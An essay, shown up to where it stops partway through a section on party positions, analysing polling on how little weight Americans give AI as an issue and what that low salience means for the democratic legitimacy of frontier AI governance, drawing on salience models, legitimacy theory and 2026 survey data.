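# Low public salience of AI and the democratic legitimacy of frontier AI governance

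## What is the problem, and what do its main terms mean?

Many people worry about artificial intelligence, but few of them give it much weight in politics. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll by the magazine The Argument of 3,008 registered US voters, conducted between May 29 and June 3. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

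A handful of companies, and the legislatures and executive branches that deal with them, are deciding how AI develops and what limits apply to it. Some of their decisions could affect everyone alive, including people who never use an AI model. Most citizens are thinking about other things, which raises the question of whether such decisions can be democratically legitimate. That question is hard to discuss without first distinguishing some terms that people often use interchangeably.

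### Frontier AI and the decisions about it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, those that can write software, do research and hold a conversation where older systems performed one narrow task. The label moves, since a model at the frontier this year will usually have fallen behind it by the next. Frontier AI governance is the body of laws, official agreements and company rules that settle how developers build, test, release and slow down these models. Four kinds of decision are at stake:

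- whether to train a model, and whether to release it
- what testing is compulsory
- who may stop a company that wants to go ahead
- how fast development goes

*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a study of attempts to govern AI globally, finds that private firms mostly decide what AI to build, with what safeguards, and when to release it. They also choose how a model should behave. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a 79-page "constitution" in January 2026 that describes the values it wants Claude to have. The document ranks Anthropic's instructions above those of the businesses that build on Claude, and theirs above those of users. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) reads the ranking as plainly showing that Anthropic makes the decisions for a product that people use in dozens of countries.

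Legislatures have done the most to make testing and disclosure compulsory. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them for serious risks, and a 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. The US executive branch has relied on agreements instead. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a Commerce Department office examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). A broader review framework followed in August, but officials did not publish its rulebook, as Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September is also voluntary, as Mascellino noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).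 Withdrawing from a voluntary agreement would break a promise but would not in itself be illegal.

Hardly anyone outside an AI company has the authority to stop it from developing a model. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and find that different groups hold them. Companies build the models and make the decisions, independent evaluators can examine the models and give warnings, and governments can regulate only within their borders. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission have a model restricted on or withdrawn from the EU market, but a withdrawal would not halt a training run in California.

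It is doubtful that anyone decides how fast AI develops. In September 2026 the heads of the largest laboratories said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this, arguing that a company can slow its own work but not its rivals', and that investors have priced in speed. Perhaps no company, voter or legislature ever chose the resulting pace. That would be awkward for any theory of legitimacy, because citizens need somebody to hold to account.

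### Salience

Salience is how much weight and attention people give an issue compared with other issues. It differs from opinion, concern and knowledge. Suppose a tenant thinks her landlord should replace the building's old wiring (an opinion) and feels uneasy whenever someone mentions it (concern), but has no idea what is wrong with it (little knowledge). When she calls the landlord, she talks about the boiler that broke last week and the latest rent increase. The wiring has low salience for her, even if her opinion is firm, and a landlord who went only by her calls would conclude that the wiring was fine.

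Political scientists make the idea precise by treating salience as a set of weights. In the standard model that Wlezien sets out in *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2003), voter *i* judges a politician by the distance, on each issue *j*, between the voter's own position *S* and the politician's position *Q*:

$$U_i = a + B\sum_{j} b_{ij}\,|S_{ij}-Q_j|^{x} + u_i$$

*U* is how well the politician suits the voter, and each *b* is the weight the voter puts on one issue. The weights sum to 1. *B* is negative, so greater distance lowers support. *a* is a constant, *u* covers everything else that sways the voter, and *x* lets large distances count more than proportionally.

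Suppose a voter gives prices a weight of 0.6, health care 0.35 and AI 0.05, and take *x* as 1. Candidate A stands 2 points from the voter on prices, 2 on health care and 8 on AI, a weighted distance of 2.3. Candidate B stands 3 points away on prices, 2 on health care and 0 on AI, a weighted distance of 2.5. The voter prefers A because A's weighted distance is smaller. A politician can therefore be very far from the public on AI and lose almost no support over it.

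Salience is relative because the weights share a fixed total, but concern need not be. Someone can be extremely worried about ten issues at once but cannot put all ten first. Good Authority (2024), a site where political scientists explain their research, points out that wildfires or a sudden flood may push crime and health care out of voters' minds even though neither issue has changed.

This also complicates the usual measure of salience, the most-important-problem question, which asks people which problem facing the country matters most. Wlezien objects that the answers mix an issue's importance with how badly things are going on it. People who care a great deal about defence will not name it if they are content with their country's defences. In Gallup data from 1973 to 2000, mentions of the economy rose when the economy weakened. An issue can also fall down the list because another has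 got worse. The 6% in The Argument's poll came from a question about people's top two issues, but it calls for the same caution because it also depends on the other issues competing with AI that week.

### Legitimacy, legality and acceptance

A decision has democratic legitimacy when it rightfully binds people because they authorized it or can control it. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Legitimacy* (2005), a primer for law students, gives the example of a law-school dean who reorganizes all first-year teaching into small cooperative groups without consulting the faculty. Even if the new method worked very well, the professors would reasonably protest that the dean had no right to decide it alone. So a decision can be correct without being legitimate, and a foolish law can still be legitimate if a properly elected legislature passed it.

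Legality is distinct from democratic legitimacy. Harry Truman had won the 1948 election when he ordered the seizure of US steel mills during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he had no legal power to do it. With frontier AI the situation is often reversed, because a company can lawfully release a model that no public body has authorized it to release. Abiri recounts a dispute that shows how little lawfulness can settle. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Abiri credits the company for resisting but objects that the answer depended on one chief executive's fortitude, when legislatures, treaties and democratic publics should settle such questions.

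Perceived legitimacy is whether people accept a decision as rightfully made, which surveys and experiments can measure. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" in roughly this sense, counting a regime as legitimate when its participants believe in it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Political Legitimacy*, 2010). Philosophers more often mean a standard that a regime can fail to meet even if everyone believes in it. In *Legitimacy and the Constitution*, Fallon (2005) similarly distinguishes legal, sociological and moral legitimacy in constitutional law. People may accept an arrangement because they have the facts wrong, or reject one that was proper. People who have never heard of a decision will not object to it, so their silence is poor evidence that they accept it.

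The political scientist Fritz Scharpf ties democratic legitimacy to the justification of collectively binding decisions backed by the force of the state (*Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, 1998). Every release of an AI model involves a public decision, because a government chooses either to permit it or to leave the matter alone, and that choice needs justifying even if one thinks the company's does not. It is fair to doubt whether the same standard applies to a private company, since nobody has to use a chatbot and car makers don't hold a referendum before launching a car. But a powerful model can put people at risk who never bought it and cannot opt out, for instance through cyberattacks.

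### Input, throughput and output

Scharpf uses Abraham Lincoln's words to distinguish two kinds of democratic legitimacy. Input legitimacy is government *by* the people, where decisions bind because they come from citizens' own preferences. Output legitimacy is government *for* the people, where decisions bind because they serve the common interest and solve problems that individuals cannot solve alone. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process between input and output, a process that earlier theorists had mostly left unexamined.

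Imagine a company has finished a model that finds security flaws in software far better than anything before it. Hospitals could use it to repair their systems, and criminals could use it to break into them. The company wants to release the model next month, but a government office must approve the release first.

Input legitimacy depends on whether citizens had a way to influence the decision. For example, parties might have debated the office's rules in an election before a legislature that voters can remove wrote them. If the company had decided alone, citizens would have had almost no input. Its customers could take their money elsewhere, but buying is a poor substitute for voting, and the hospital patients at risk may not be customers.

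Output legitimacy depends on what the release does. If hospitals repair their systems faster than criminals attack them, the public has gained. Scharpf also includes protection against abuse of power in output legitimacy, so approving the model as a favour to a large donor would count against the office's decision even if no attack followed.

*Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) lists five criteria for throughput legitimacy: efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. In this case, the office needs enough time and skill to test the model, and someone has to answer for the approval. Outsiders should be able to see the reasons for it, and hospitals and small firms should get a hearing alongside the developer. These criteria can conflict with other aims or with each other, since publishing the full test results might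 help attackers, and a consultation wide enough to satisfy everybody might take longer than the model stays in use.

How far one kind of legitimacy can stand in for another is disputed. Schmidt thinks that good results may offset weak participation, and vice versa, but that even the best procedure cannot make up for a lack of either. Bad procedure, however, undermines both. When charges of nepotism and abusive contracting brought down Jacques Santer's European Commission in 1999, the scandal also obscured what the Commission had achieved. Scharpf's *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2003) takes a stricter position, arguing that strong performance on one dimension never fully replaces what a national democracy lacks on another. A still stricter view is that good results make a decision desirable but give the decision-maker no authority, since a benevolent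 dictator could produce them too. On this view, a company with an excellent safety record deserves gratitude, but the record does not give it authority.

Output has another weakness as a source of legitimacy in the imagined case, because nobody yet knows the results on the day of the decision. That day, the office can cite its forecast, its procedure and its mandate from the legislature.

### What inattention might do

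Suppose that almost nobody outside the industry notices the approval. One could argue that this inattention removes the approval's legitimacy, because people cannot authorize what they have not noticed. One could also argue that it only weakens that legitimacy, or that it makes no difference as long as citizens could intervene if they wished.

Existing democratic practice lends some support to the view that a power to intervene is enough. Central banks and regulators make many decisions that voters ignore. According to Scharpf, legislation sets their purposes, and an ordinary majority could reverse their decisions or end their independence if they persistently defied preferences that are salient to the public. Scharpf also argues that a policy needs more legitimation when the preferences it might violate are more salient, and suggests that this is one reason Europeans did little to question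 the legitimacy of European institutions for decades.

AI governance can need strong justification even if few people rank AI as a high priority. Scharpf's examples of policies that need such justification are those that interfere significantly with life, liberty or property, and a risk of extinction bears on life wherever AI ranks in a poll. The reserve power also depends on preferences being salient, so a public that pays little attention to AI may hold that power for years and never use it.

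Inattention can weaken legitimacy only if legitimacy comes in degrees. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) grades the legitimacy of AI governance as strong, adequate, strained or failing. Legitimacy is strained when an arrangement delegates to non-democratic actors. It fails when private actors exercise something like governmental authority with no democratic authorization and no accountability to the people affected. None of the four grades is defined by how many citizens are paying attention, so attention can matter on this scale only indirectly, for example if legislators stop explaining their decisions when nobody is watching.

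"Could intervene" also has to mean "could intervene in time to change the outcome", because a vote every few years is little use against a decision that nobody can undo by the time anyone notices it. Rosenbacke and colleagues likewise count an intervention as control only if it can still change the outcome. The central question is whether low public attention to a decision about frontier AI in itself removes or reduces the decision's democratic legitimacy, or whether that legitimacy remains intact as long as citizens have a working way to learn of the decision and change it in time.

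## How highly does the public rank AI among its concerns?

When interviewers ask Americans to name the country's most important problem, about 1% mention computers or technology, the category that most plausibly includes answers about AI. In a different poll in October 2026, 35% of Americans counted AI among the most important issues in their vote. Both figures are probably sound. They differ because the pollsters asked for different kinds of answers, so any single figure for the salience of AI depends on the question format.

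### Answers in people's own words

For decades, Gallup has asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. People answer in their own words and may name more than one problem, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table shows that in September 2026, 1% gave answers in the category "Advancement of computers/technology", compared with 30% for the government or poor leadership, 13% for the cost of living, 11% for the economy in general and 10% for immigration. All the percentages for that month add up to 133%, or about 1.3 answers per person.

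Eighteen categories drew more than technology's 1%, and fifteen others tied with it, including crime, unemployment, terrorism and the environment. Americans presumably still worry about crime and losing their jobs, but most people give only one answer, perhaps two, and in 2026 a large share of those answers were about the government and prices. The 1% result means that AI is not among the few problems foremost in people's minds, but it doesn't distinguish a problem that people consider trivial from one that they would have named fifth.

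It is also unclear which answers the 1% includes, because Gallup's table has no row for AI and no note on which answers go into the technology row. A person who fears losing work to a chatbot may say only "jobs", which a coder will file under unemployment. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck from a firm that tests which messages win support for Democrats, argues that voters experience the rise of AI and the cost of living as one threat. If so, the inflation row may include some unease about AI.

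AI would still rank low even if every answer Gallup filed in September under unemployment (1%) and "other non-economic" problems (5%) had really been about AI. Adding those answers to the technology row would give 7%, an implausibly high estimate for AI that is still below immigration's share.

Other open-ended questions give similar results. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters between October 10 and 12, "What do you think is the most important problem facing the U.S. today?" Inflation came first with 22%, ahead of presidential leadership (14%) and the economy (12%). YouGov sorted the answers under 17 headings, none of them for AI or technology, and put 2% under "Other". At most about 2% of respondents therefore named AI, unless the coders put it under another heading such as the economy.

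Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) reports a survey of registered voters from July 6 to 12. It asked them to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to discuss. AI might do a little better on this question than on one about the country's worst problem, since voters may want to hear about a subject without considering it the worst problem. Economic issues drew 29%, about half of it for the cost of living, followed by government ethics and reform (9%), immigration (7%) and health care (5%). Pew listed every answer that reached 4%, and AI was not among them.

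Open-ended questions give lower-ranked concerns the best chance of appearing when people can name several priorities. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a survey by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, asked 1,146 adults from December 4 to 8, 2025, to name up to five issues that the government should work on in the coming year. About seven in ten mentioned an economic issue, 44% immigration and 41% health care. AP-NORC's summary includes issues as rarely named as women's rights and abortion (4%) but doesn't mention AI. This omission is weak evidence that few people named AI, because a summary can leave out an issue for many reasons, but AP-NORC would probably have reported it if AI had surged into the public's top five.

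### How much a reading of 1% can show

Gallup recorded mentions of technology at below 0.5% in May, June and July 2026 and at 1% in August and September. The change is much too small to establish that mentions rose, although the reported figures imply that they at least doubled.

Gallup's polls are small enough that, after rounding, one more person naming AI could change the published percentage. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,001 adults by telephone for its April 2026 survey, so 1% is about ten people. Ignoring the weighting used to make the sample match the population, "less than 0.5%" means that at most five people named AI, and "1%" means that six to fifteen did.

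Suppose the true counts were four people in July and ten in August, or 0.4% and 1%. With two separate samples of *n* people each, the difference between the shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ has a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With *n* at 1,000, this comes to about 0.73 percentage points, more than the 0.6-point difference between the two months, so chance alone could easily produce the change. The formula also understates the poll's error because it assumes a simple random sample. Such a sample of 1,001 people would have an overall margin of about 3.1 points, but Gallup reports 4. Scaling 0.73 in proportion gives about 0.9.

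Combining months reduces the margin of error somewhat. If the share was 0.4% in each of the three earlier months and 1% in both later ones, the margin shrinks to roughly 0.6 points, about the same as the difference. A small rise over the summer is therefore possible but uncertain. A reading of 2% would be stronger evidence of a rise.

### Choosing from a list

Far more people call AI an important issue when pollsters mention it. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults, conducted from October 8 to 12, in which 35% put AI among the most important issues in their vote. In the same poll, 85% said this of the economy, 84% of the cost of living, 69% of health care and 64% of the war with Iran.

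These five figures add up to 337%, so the average person counted more than three of the five issues as most important. It is much easier for an issue to be one of someone's most important than to be the first one they think of. This difference helps small issues more than large ones. Economic problems of all kinds drew 31% in Gallup's open-ended question in September, and the economy drew 85% here, not quite three times as much. Health care drew 3% in Gallup's question and 69% here, while AI drew about 1% and 35%. An issue that many people already name first has limited room to grow, but one that ranks fourth or fifth for millions of people barely shows up until they can give several answers.

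People also express more concern about AI when they rate each issue separately than when they answer an open-ended question. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of adults were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, more than the 44% who were very concerned about people being unable to find work. In the same July survey, fewer than 4% named AI in response to Pew's open-ended question. This gap is not unique to AI. In the Pew survey, 56% were very concerned about gas prices, yet only 2% named fuel prices to Gallup that month as the country's most important problem.

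Small differences in wording also matter. Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, found that 84% of registered voters called the economy "very important" to their vote. Khatib (2026), in *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices*, repeats this Pew figure but changes the phrase to "extremely important". The same article also says that 50% of registered voters call the economy extremely important, tied with health care and followed by the Iran war. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, Gallup's account of its October poll, gives the same order, so the 50% is very likely Gallup's. Much of the 34-point gap between the Pew and Gallup figures probably comes from the difference between "very" and "extremely".

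The Gallup poll, conducted from October 1 to 19, also included a question about data centers, which house the computers that run AI. According to EconoTimes, 30% of registered voters rated data center construction as extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the Iran war. That 30% is high for a subject that hardly appears in open-ended answers. However, it is a poor measure of the salience of frontier AI governance, because people may care about a data center that could be built nearby and affect their electricity bills without having a view on how a company tests its models.

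The voter from the previous section, who gives prices a weight of 0.6, health care 0.35 and AI 0.05, would answer "prices" to Gallup and would add health care if a pollster asked for the top two issues. If asked to mark every important issue on a list, the same voter might well mark AI too, even though the weights haven't changed. For politicians who want to know whether this voter would abandon them over AI, the weight of 0.05 is what matters, and the first two answers reflect it better than the third.

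Long lists of issues show where AI stands among the middling and minor concerns that an open-ended question misses. Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues in early 2026, though AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue. The ranking is plausible, but the slide it appears on includes neither the question nor the sample, so it is unclear whether "importance" means a rating, a choice between pairs of issues or something else.

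### What voters said about AI in November 2026

The midterm elections on November 3 tested whether any of this carried over into votes. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, described its post-election polling at a Newsweek event a week later. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as calling AI "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote". In the same election, local measures on data centers went heavily against the developers.

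Cygnal's figure helps to separate two explanations for why more people choose AI when polls list the issues: the list reminds them of AI, or it usually lets them choose several issues. Buchanan's word "option" suggests that Cygnal's respondents saw AI on a list, and still only 1% chose it. If so, the reminder made little difference, and most of the gap between 1% and 35% comes from how many issues people may pick. Mills gives neither the sample nor the wording of the question, so this is only a reasonable inference.

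Newspapers could accurately report both that a third of Americans considered AI important to their vote in the election and that AI swayed one voter in a hundred. A report that a large share of voters "cited AI" is hard to interpret without knowing how many other issues the same people cited.

Few senior congressional staff expect AI to be a top issue for voters. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' survey *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Only 6% picked AI or data centers, with almost no difference between Democrats (7%) and Republicans (5%), while 93% picked inflation. Staffers are not a sample of the public, but their expectations matter because they advise the people who vote on AI laws. A member of Congress whose staff expects voters to be thinking about prices has less reason to spend time on AI, whatever the public would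 say if asked about it directly.

### Has AI risen since 2023?

The public hardly ranks AI among its concerns in the open-ended figures. Gallup (2024) recorded no mentions of computers or technology in October and November 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release. The share was below 0.5% for the next three months and 1% in March and April 2024. It was also 1% in August and September 2026, although AI models had become far more capable and widely used by then.

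Gallup (2026) recorded mentions of technology at 1% in December 2025 and April 2026, and at less than 0.5% in the other five months from November 2025 to May 2026. Mentions of police brutality, by comparison, reached 3% in December, higher than technology in any of these months, but had disappeared by March.

This might have changed in September 2026, when the laboratory heads issued public warnings and AI received far more attention than usual. Gallup's technology row was at 1% in August, before most of this, and at 1% again in September. But the September poll may have missed much of the news, because in most recent years Gallup has finished that month's interviews around the middle of the month. The Economist/YouGov poll in the second week of October was late enough to pick up any change, and all the answers that fitted none of its headings still added up to only 2%.

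So the surge did not bring AI close to the top problems, though it could have moved AI from eighth to fourth in many people's minds without either poll detecting it. The 35% in AP-NORC's October poll might reflect such a shift, but a single reading cannot show a change. The best evidence of a rise is still Blue Rose Research's ranking, which came months before September. That ranking is consistent with the flat Gallup row, because an issue can pass many others in the lower half of a list before anyone puts it first.

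Open-ended rankings can also change quickly. The share of Americans naming an economic problem in Gallup's poll rose from 22% in October 2007 to 86% in February 2009, as the financial crisis spread. It can fall just as far for reasons that have little to do with the economy. In July 2020, only 9% named an economic problem despite high unemployment, because the pandemic had displaced other concerns. AI's 1% was measured in 2026, during a war and a period of high prices, so it may not last.

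Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expect public concern about AI to rise. In *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*, 96 people forecast how many will put AI or technology first in January 2028, and their combined estimate is 11.7%. That would be slightly more than the share Gallup recorded for immigration in September 2026. Some of the reasons listed on the page favor a lower figure, including that technology had stayed below 0.5% despite three years of AI news. Because those years show little sign of a gradual climb, the forecast is a guess about whether a large event will occur, perhaps a wave of layoffs or a serious accident.

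### Other countries

All of these figures are American, and Americans differ from most of the world in what they consider their country's biggest problem. Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked about 1,000 people aged 15 or over in each of 107 countries about their country's biggest problem. According to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026), the economy came first worldwide, but politics came first in the United States and only eight other countries. Taiwan, which is under growing pressure from China, was the only place where a significantly higher share of people named politics than in the United States.

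AI's rank depends on what else worries people, which varies by country. In the United States, AI competes with anger at the government, which 30% of Gallup's respondents named in September 2026. In most other countries it competes mainly with economic worries, which might either crowd it out or, if people fear for their jobs, give them a way to talk about it. Its American rank therefore can't be assumed to hold in Britain, Germany or Japan. But AI is unlikely to rank near the top in many other countries, because it would have to overtake jobs and prices, and it has not come close to doing that in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are.

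### How low, and where it is rising

The table sets out the main American results, starting with the questions that allow the fewest answers.

| Poll | Who answered | What they had to do | AI or nearest item | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, July 6–12, 2026 | Registered voters | Name one issue for candidates to talk about | Under 4% | Economic issues, 29% |
| The Economist/YouGov, October 10–12, 2026 | 1,403 registered voters | Name the most important problem | No category; "Other" 2% | Inflation, 22% |
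| Cygnal, after November 3, 2026, in Mills | Voters | Say what drove their vote | 1%, last | Not given |
| Gallup, September 2026 | Adults | Name the most important problem, with several answers allowed | Technology, 1% | Government, 30% |
| AP-NORC, October 8–12, 2026, in EconoTimes | 1,119 adults | Say which issues are among the most important in their vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| Gallup, October 1–19, 2026, in EconoTimes and Khatib | Registered voters | Rate each issue | Data-center construction, 30% "extremely important" | Economy and health care, 50% each |

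AI ranks near the bottom of the issues Americans name as their top priority. About 1% name it, or perhaps 2% to 3% if coders filed some answers about AI under other headings, and there is no firm sign that this share has grown since early 2024. About a third of the public considers AI one concern among several. That share seems to be rising, but the evidence is a single ranking with few details attached. Concern at that level may be enough for a politician to mention AI in a speech, but the share of votes at risk is closer to 1%.

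## Why do people who worry about AI rarely rank it first?

Many people who worry about AI, including most of those who think it likely to cause human extinction, still rank other issues above it. Polls on AI offer some direct support for three explanations: people expect the harm to fall mainly on others, they experience part of it as higher bills or less secure jobs, and they see little difference between the parties. Other common explanations, such as that learning about policy takes effort and that people discount distant harms, rest mostly on research about other issues. None of these polls isolates a cause, so even for the first three explanations, they show only that people's answers are consistent with them.

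### How worried Americans are

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults from September 24 to 28, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said it was developing too slowly. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on September 30, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned.

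*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with different wordings, because a loaded question could produce figures like these. All five used random samples of US adults and found more negative views than positive ones. The size of the gap depended partly on whether people could choose a middle answer. Pew offered one in June 2026 and found 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned and 37% equally both. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said more harm while 34% said more good. In an Ipsos survey in October, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good", so about four in five chose neither extreme.

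Worry about extinction also appears weaker when pollsters ask whether it is likely rather than whether it is possible. People can be "concerned" about an outcome because they think it is likely, or because it would be terrible even if it is unlikely. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a September Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. When The Argument asked registered voters whether extinction was likely, 27% said it was.

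General worry about AI has been flat for three years. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows that the share of U.S. adults more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026. The exception is adults under 30, among whom the share rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026.

### Expecting extinction and voting on something else

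Of all the voters in The Argument's poll, 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues. That may sound like a large group with a peculiar indifference to catastrophe. But it is also the figure to expect if the belief had no bearing on priorities at all. Since 27% of voters hold the belief and 94% leave AI out of their top two, the share who do both would be

$$0.27 \times 0.94 \approx 0.254$$

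or about 25%. So voters who expect extinction seem to rank AI about as rarely as everyone else. That is still surprising. If even half of them had put AI in their top two, at least 13% of all voters would have done so, more than twice the 6% in the poll.

The published figures are rounded too coarsely to show whether expecting extinction makes voters more likely to rank AI highly. Subtracting 25% from 27% leaves 2% of voters who expect extinction and rank AI in their top two, or about 7% of those who expect it. But the 27% could be anything from 26.5% to 27.5%, and the 25% anything from 24.5% to 25.5%, so the remainder could be as low as 1% or as high as 3%. At 1%, about 4% of those who expect extinction rank AI in their top two, roughly half the rate among other voters. At 3%, 11% do, about three times the rate among other voters.

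However the figures are rounded, about nine in ten of those who expect extinction leave AI out of their top two. A low ranking doesn't show that they "don't care", despite the poll's headline.

### Harm that falls on other people

In 1978 the communication researcher Harold Zucker distinguished obtrusive issues, which people experience directly, from unobtrusive ones, which they know mainly from the news. He found that news coverage influenced concern about unobtrusive issues such as pollution, but had little effect on concern about obtrusive ones such as the cost of living.

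AI is hard to fit into this distinction because people often use the technology but seldom experience its harm. Nearly half of Americans view AI favorably and even more use it every week, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). Americans are also more likely to expect AI to harm society than themselves. In Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026), 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 31% expected one on themselves.

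The gap is wider for jobs. McClain and Park report that 71% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over two decades. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that only 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Part of the difference may come from the wording, because the first question is about expectations and the second is about worry.

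A March 2026 online survey by Blue Rose Research kept the wording constant and still found a large gap. In it, 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI, and 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year. The 56% is probably too high, because only 52% were concerned about such a job loss for any reason, which would include AI. Mentioning AI apparently makes people express worry they otherwise wouldn't.

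Using AI doesn't seem to reassure people. In an older YouGov poll, 63% of frequent users of AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Gallup found a similar pattern across countries in 2026, with people in wealthy countries that have many daily users tending to be more fearful about the future (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). If contact with AI were enough to make it a priority, heavy users should rank it higher, but these findings cover only fears.

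The Argument's analysts, Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, also think the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. They point out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most widespread. That fits Zucker's distinction, although the comparison is between industries, not between people who work in them and people who don't. Data centers are perhaps better evidence, since residents can see them and may pay for them through their electricity bills. In October, 30% of registered voters called data center construction extremely important to their vote.

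### Worry that people file under something else

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He pictured self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Gallup might well count an answer like his under unemployment.

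Worries about electricity may hide even more of the public's concern about AI. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 29% said that their biggest concern was higher electricity costs, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses as AI improves. Someone whose main objection to AI is the electricity bill would probably tell a pollster that the problem is prices. Electricity prices rose 6.9% in 2025, and data centers accounted for about 40% of the growth in demand, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026). In the same article, Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, expected AI to be "background music" in the year's politics, making people more anxious about the economy without dominating the campaign. The November results were fairly consistent with his forecast.

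However, there can't be very many hidden answers, since even a generous recount of Gallup's September poll brings AI to only 7%. This explanation also does little to explain the answers of voters in The Argument's poll who expect extinction, because a person who says "prices" may be thinking of data centers but is unlikely to mean human extinction.

### Little room at the top

Some surveys ask people to name only their top two issues, and in 2026 many people had other pressing concerns that could fill both places. In a December 2025 Blue Rose Research survey, 61% said their life had become less affordable over the past year. For these people, AI may have to displace the cost of living to reach the top two.

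This arithmetic applies to every issue, so it explains why most issues rank low but not why AI is one of them. It also implies that AI should rise when another problem recedes, and there is little sign of this so far. Gallup's technology category stood at 1% both in the spring of 2024, before the war with Iran, and during the war. But AI was much less capable in 2024, so the comparison is a weak test.

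### The cost of learning about AI policy

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs argued that most voters have good reason to stay uninformed about policy, which political scientists call rational ignorance. Let *p* be the chance that one person's vote decides the election, *B* the benefit to that person if the better candidate wins, and *c* the cost of finding out which candidate that is. The net gain from learning is

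$$G = pB - c$$

Suppose a voter values their own life at $10 million and believes that one candidate's AI policy would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. *B* is then $100,000. If the chance of casting the deciding vote is one in 10 million, *pB* is one cent, and even the ten minutes it takes to read an article are worth more than that to the voter. So a purely selfish voter could expect extinction and still not bother to learn about AI policy.

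The result changes if the voter cares about other people. The same reduction in risk for 340 million Americans, valued in the same way, makes *pB* about $3.4 million. Voters who gave strangers even a small fraction of the weight they give themselves would have good reason to learn about AI. How far rational ignorance applies therefore depends on how selfish voters are, and many of them vote even though a purely selfish calculation would rarely justify it.

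The evidence on AI is thin but consistent with Downs. In March 2026, 53% of adults said they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), about the same as the 51% in April 2025, despite a year of heavy news coverage.

But ignorance is a poor explanation for a low ranking. Few people who rank inflation first have studied monetary policy; they learned about prices by shopping. The effort of learning matters more for an issue like AI safety testing, which people don't learn about in an ordinary week. Rational ignorance is therefore more a reason why Zucker's distinction matters than a competing explanation.

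### Parties that have not divided clearly

In Wlezien's model of voting, an issue helps a voter choose between candidates only if one candidate's position is closer to the voter's own. If both candidates are equally far from the voter on AI, the issue lowers the voter's support for both by the same amount, however much weight the voter gives it. The voter then has little reason to think about AI when deciding how to vote.

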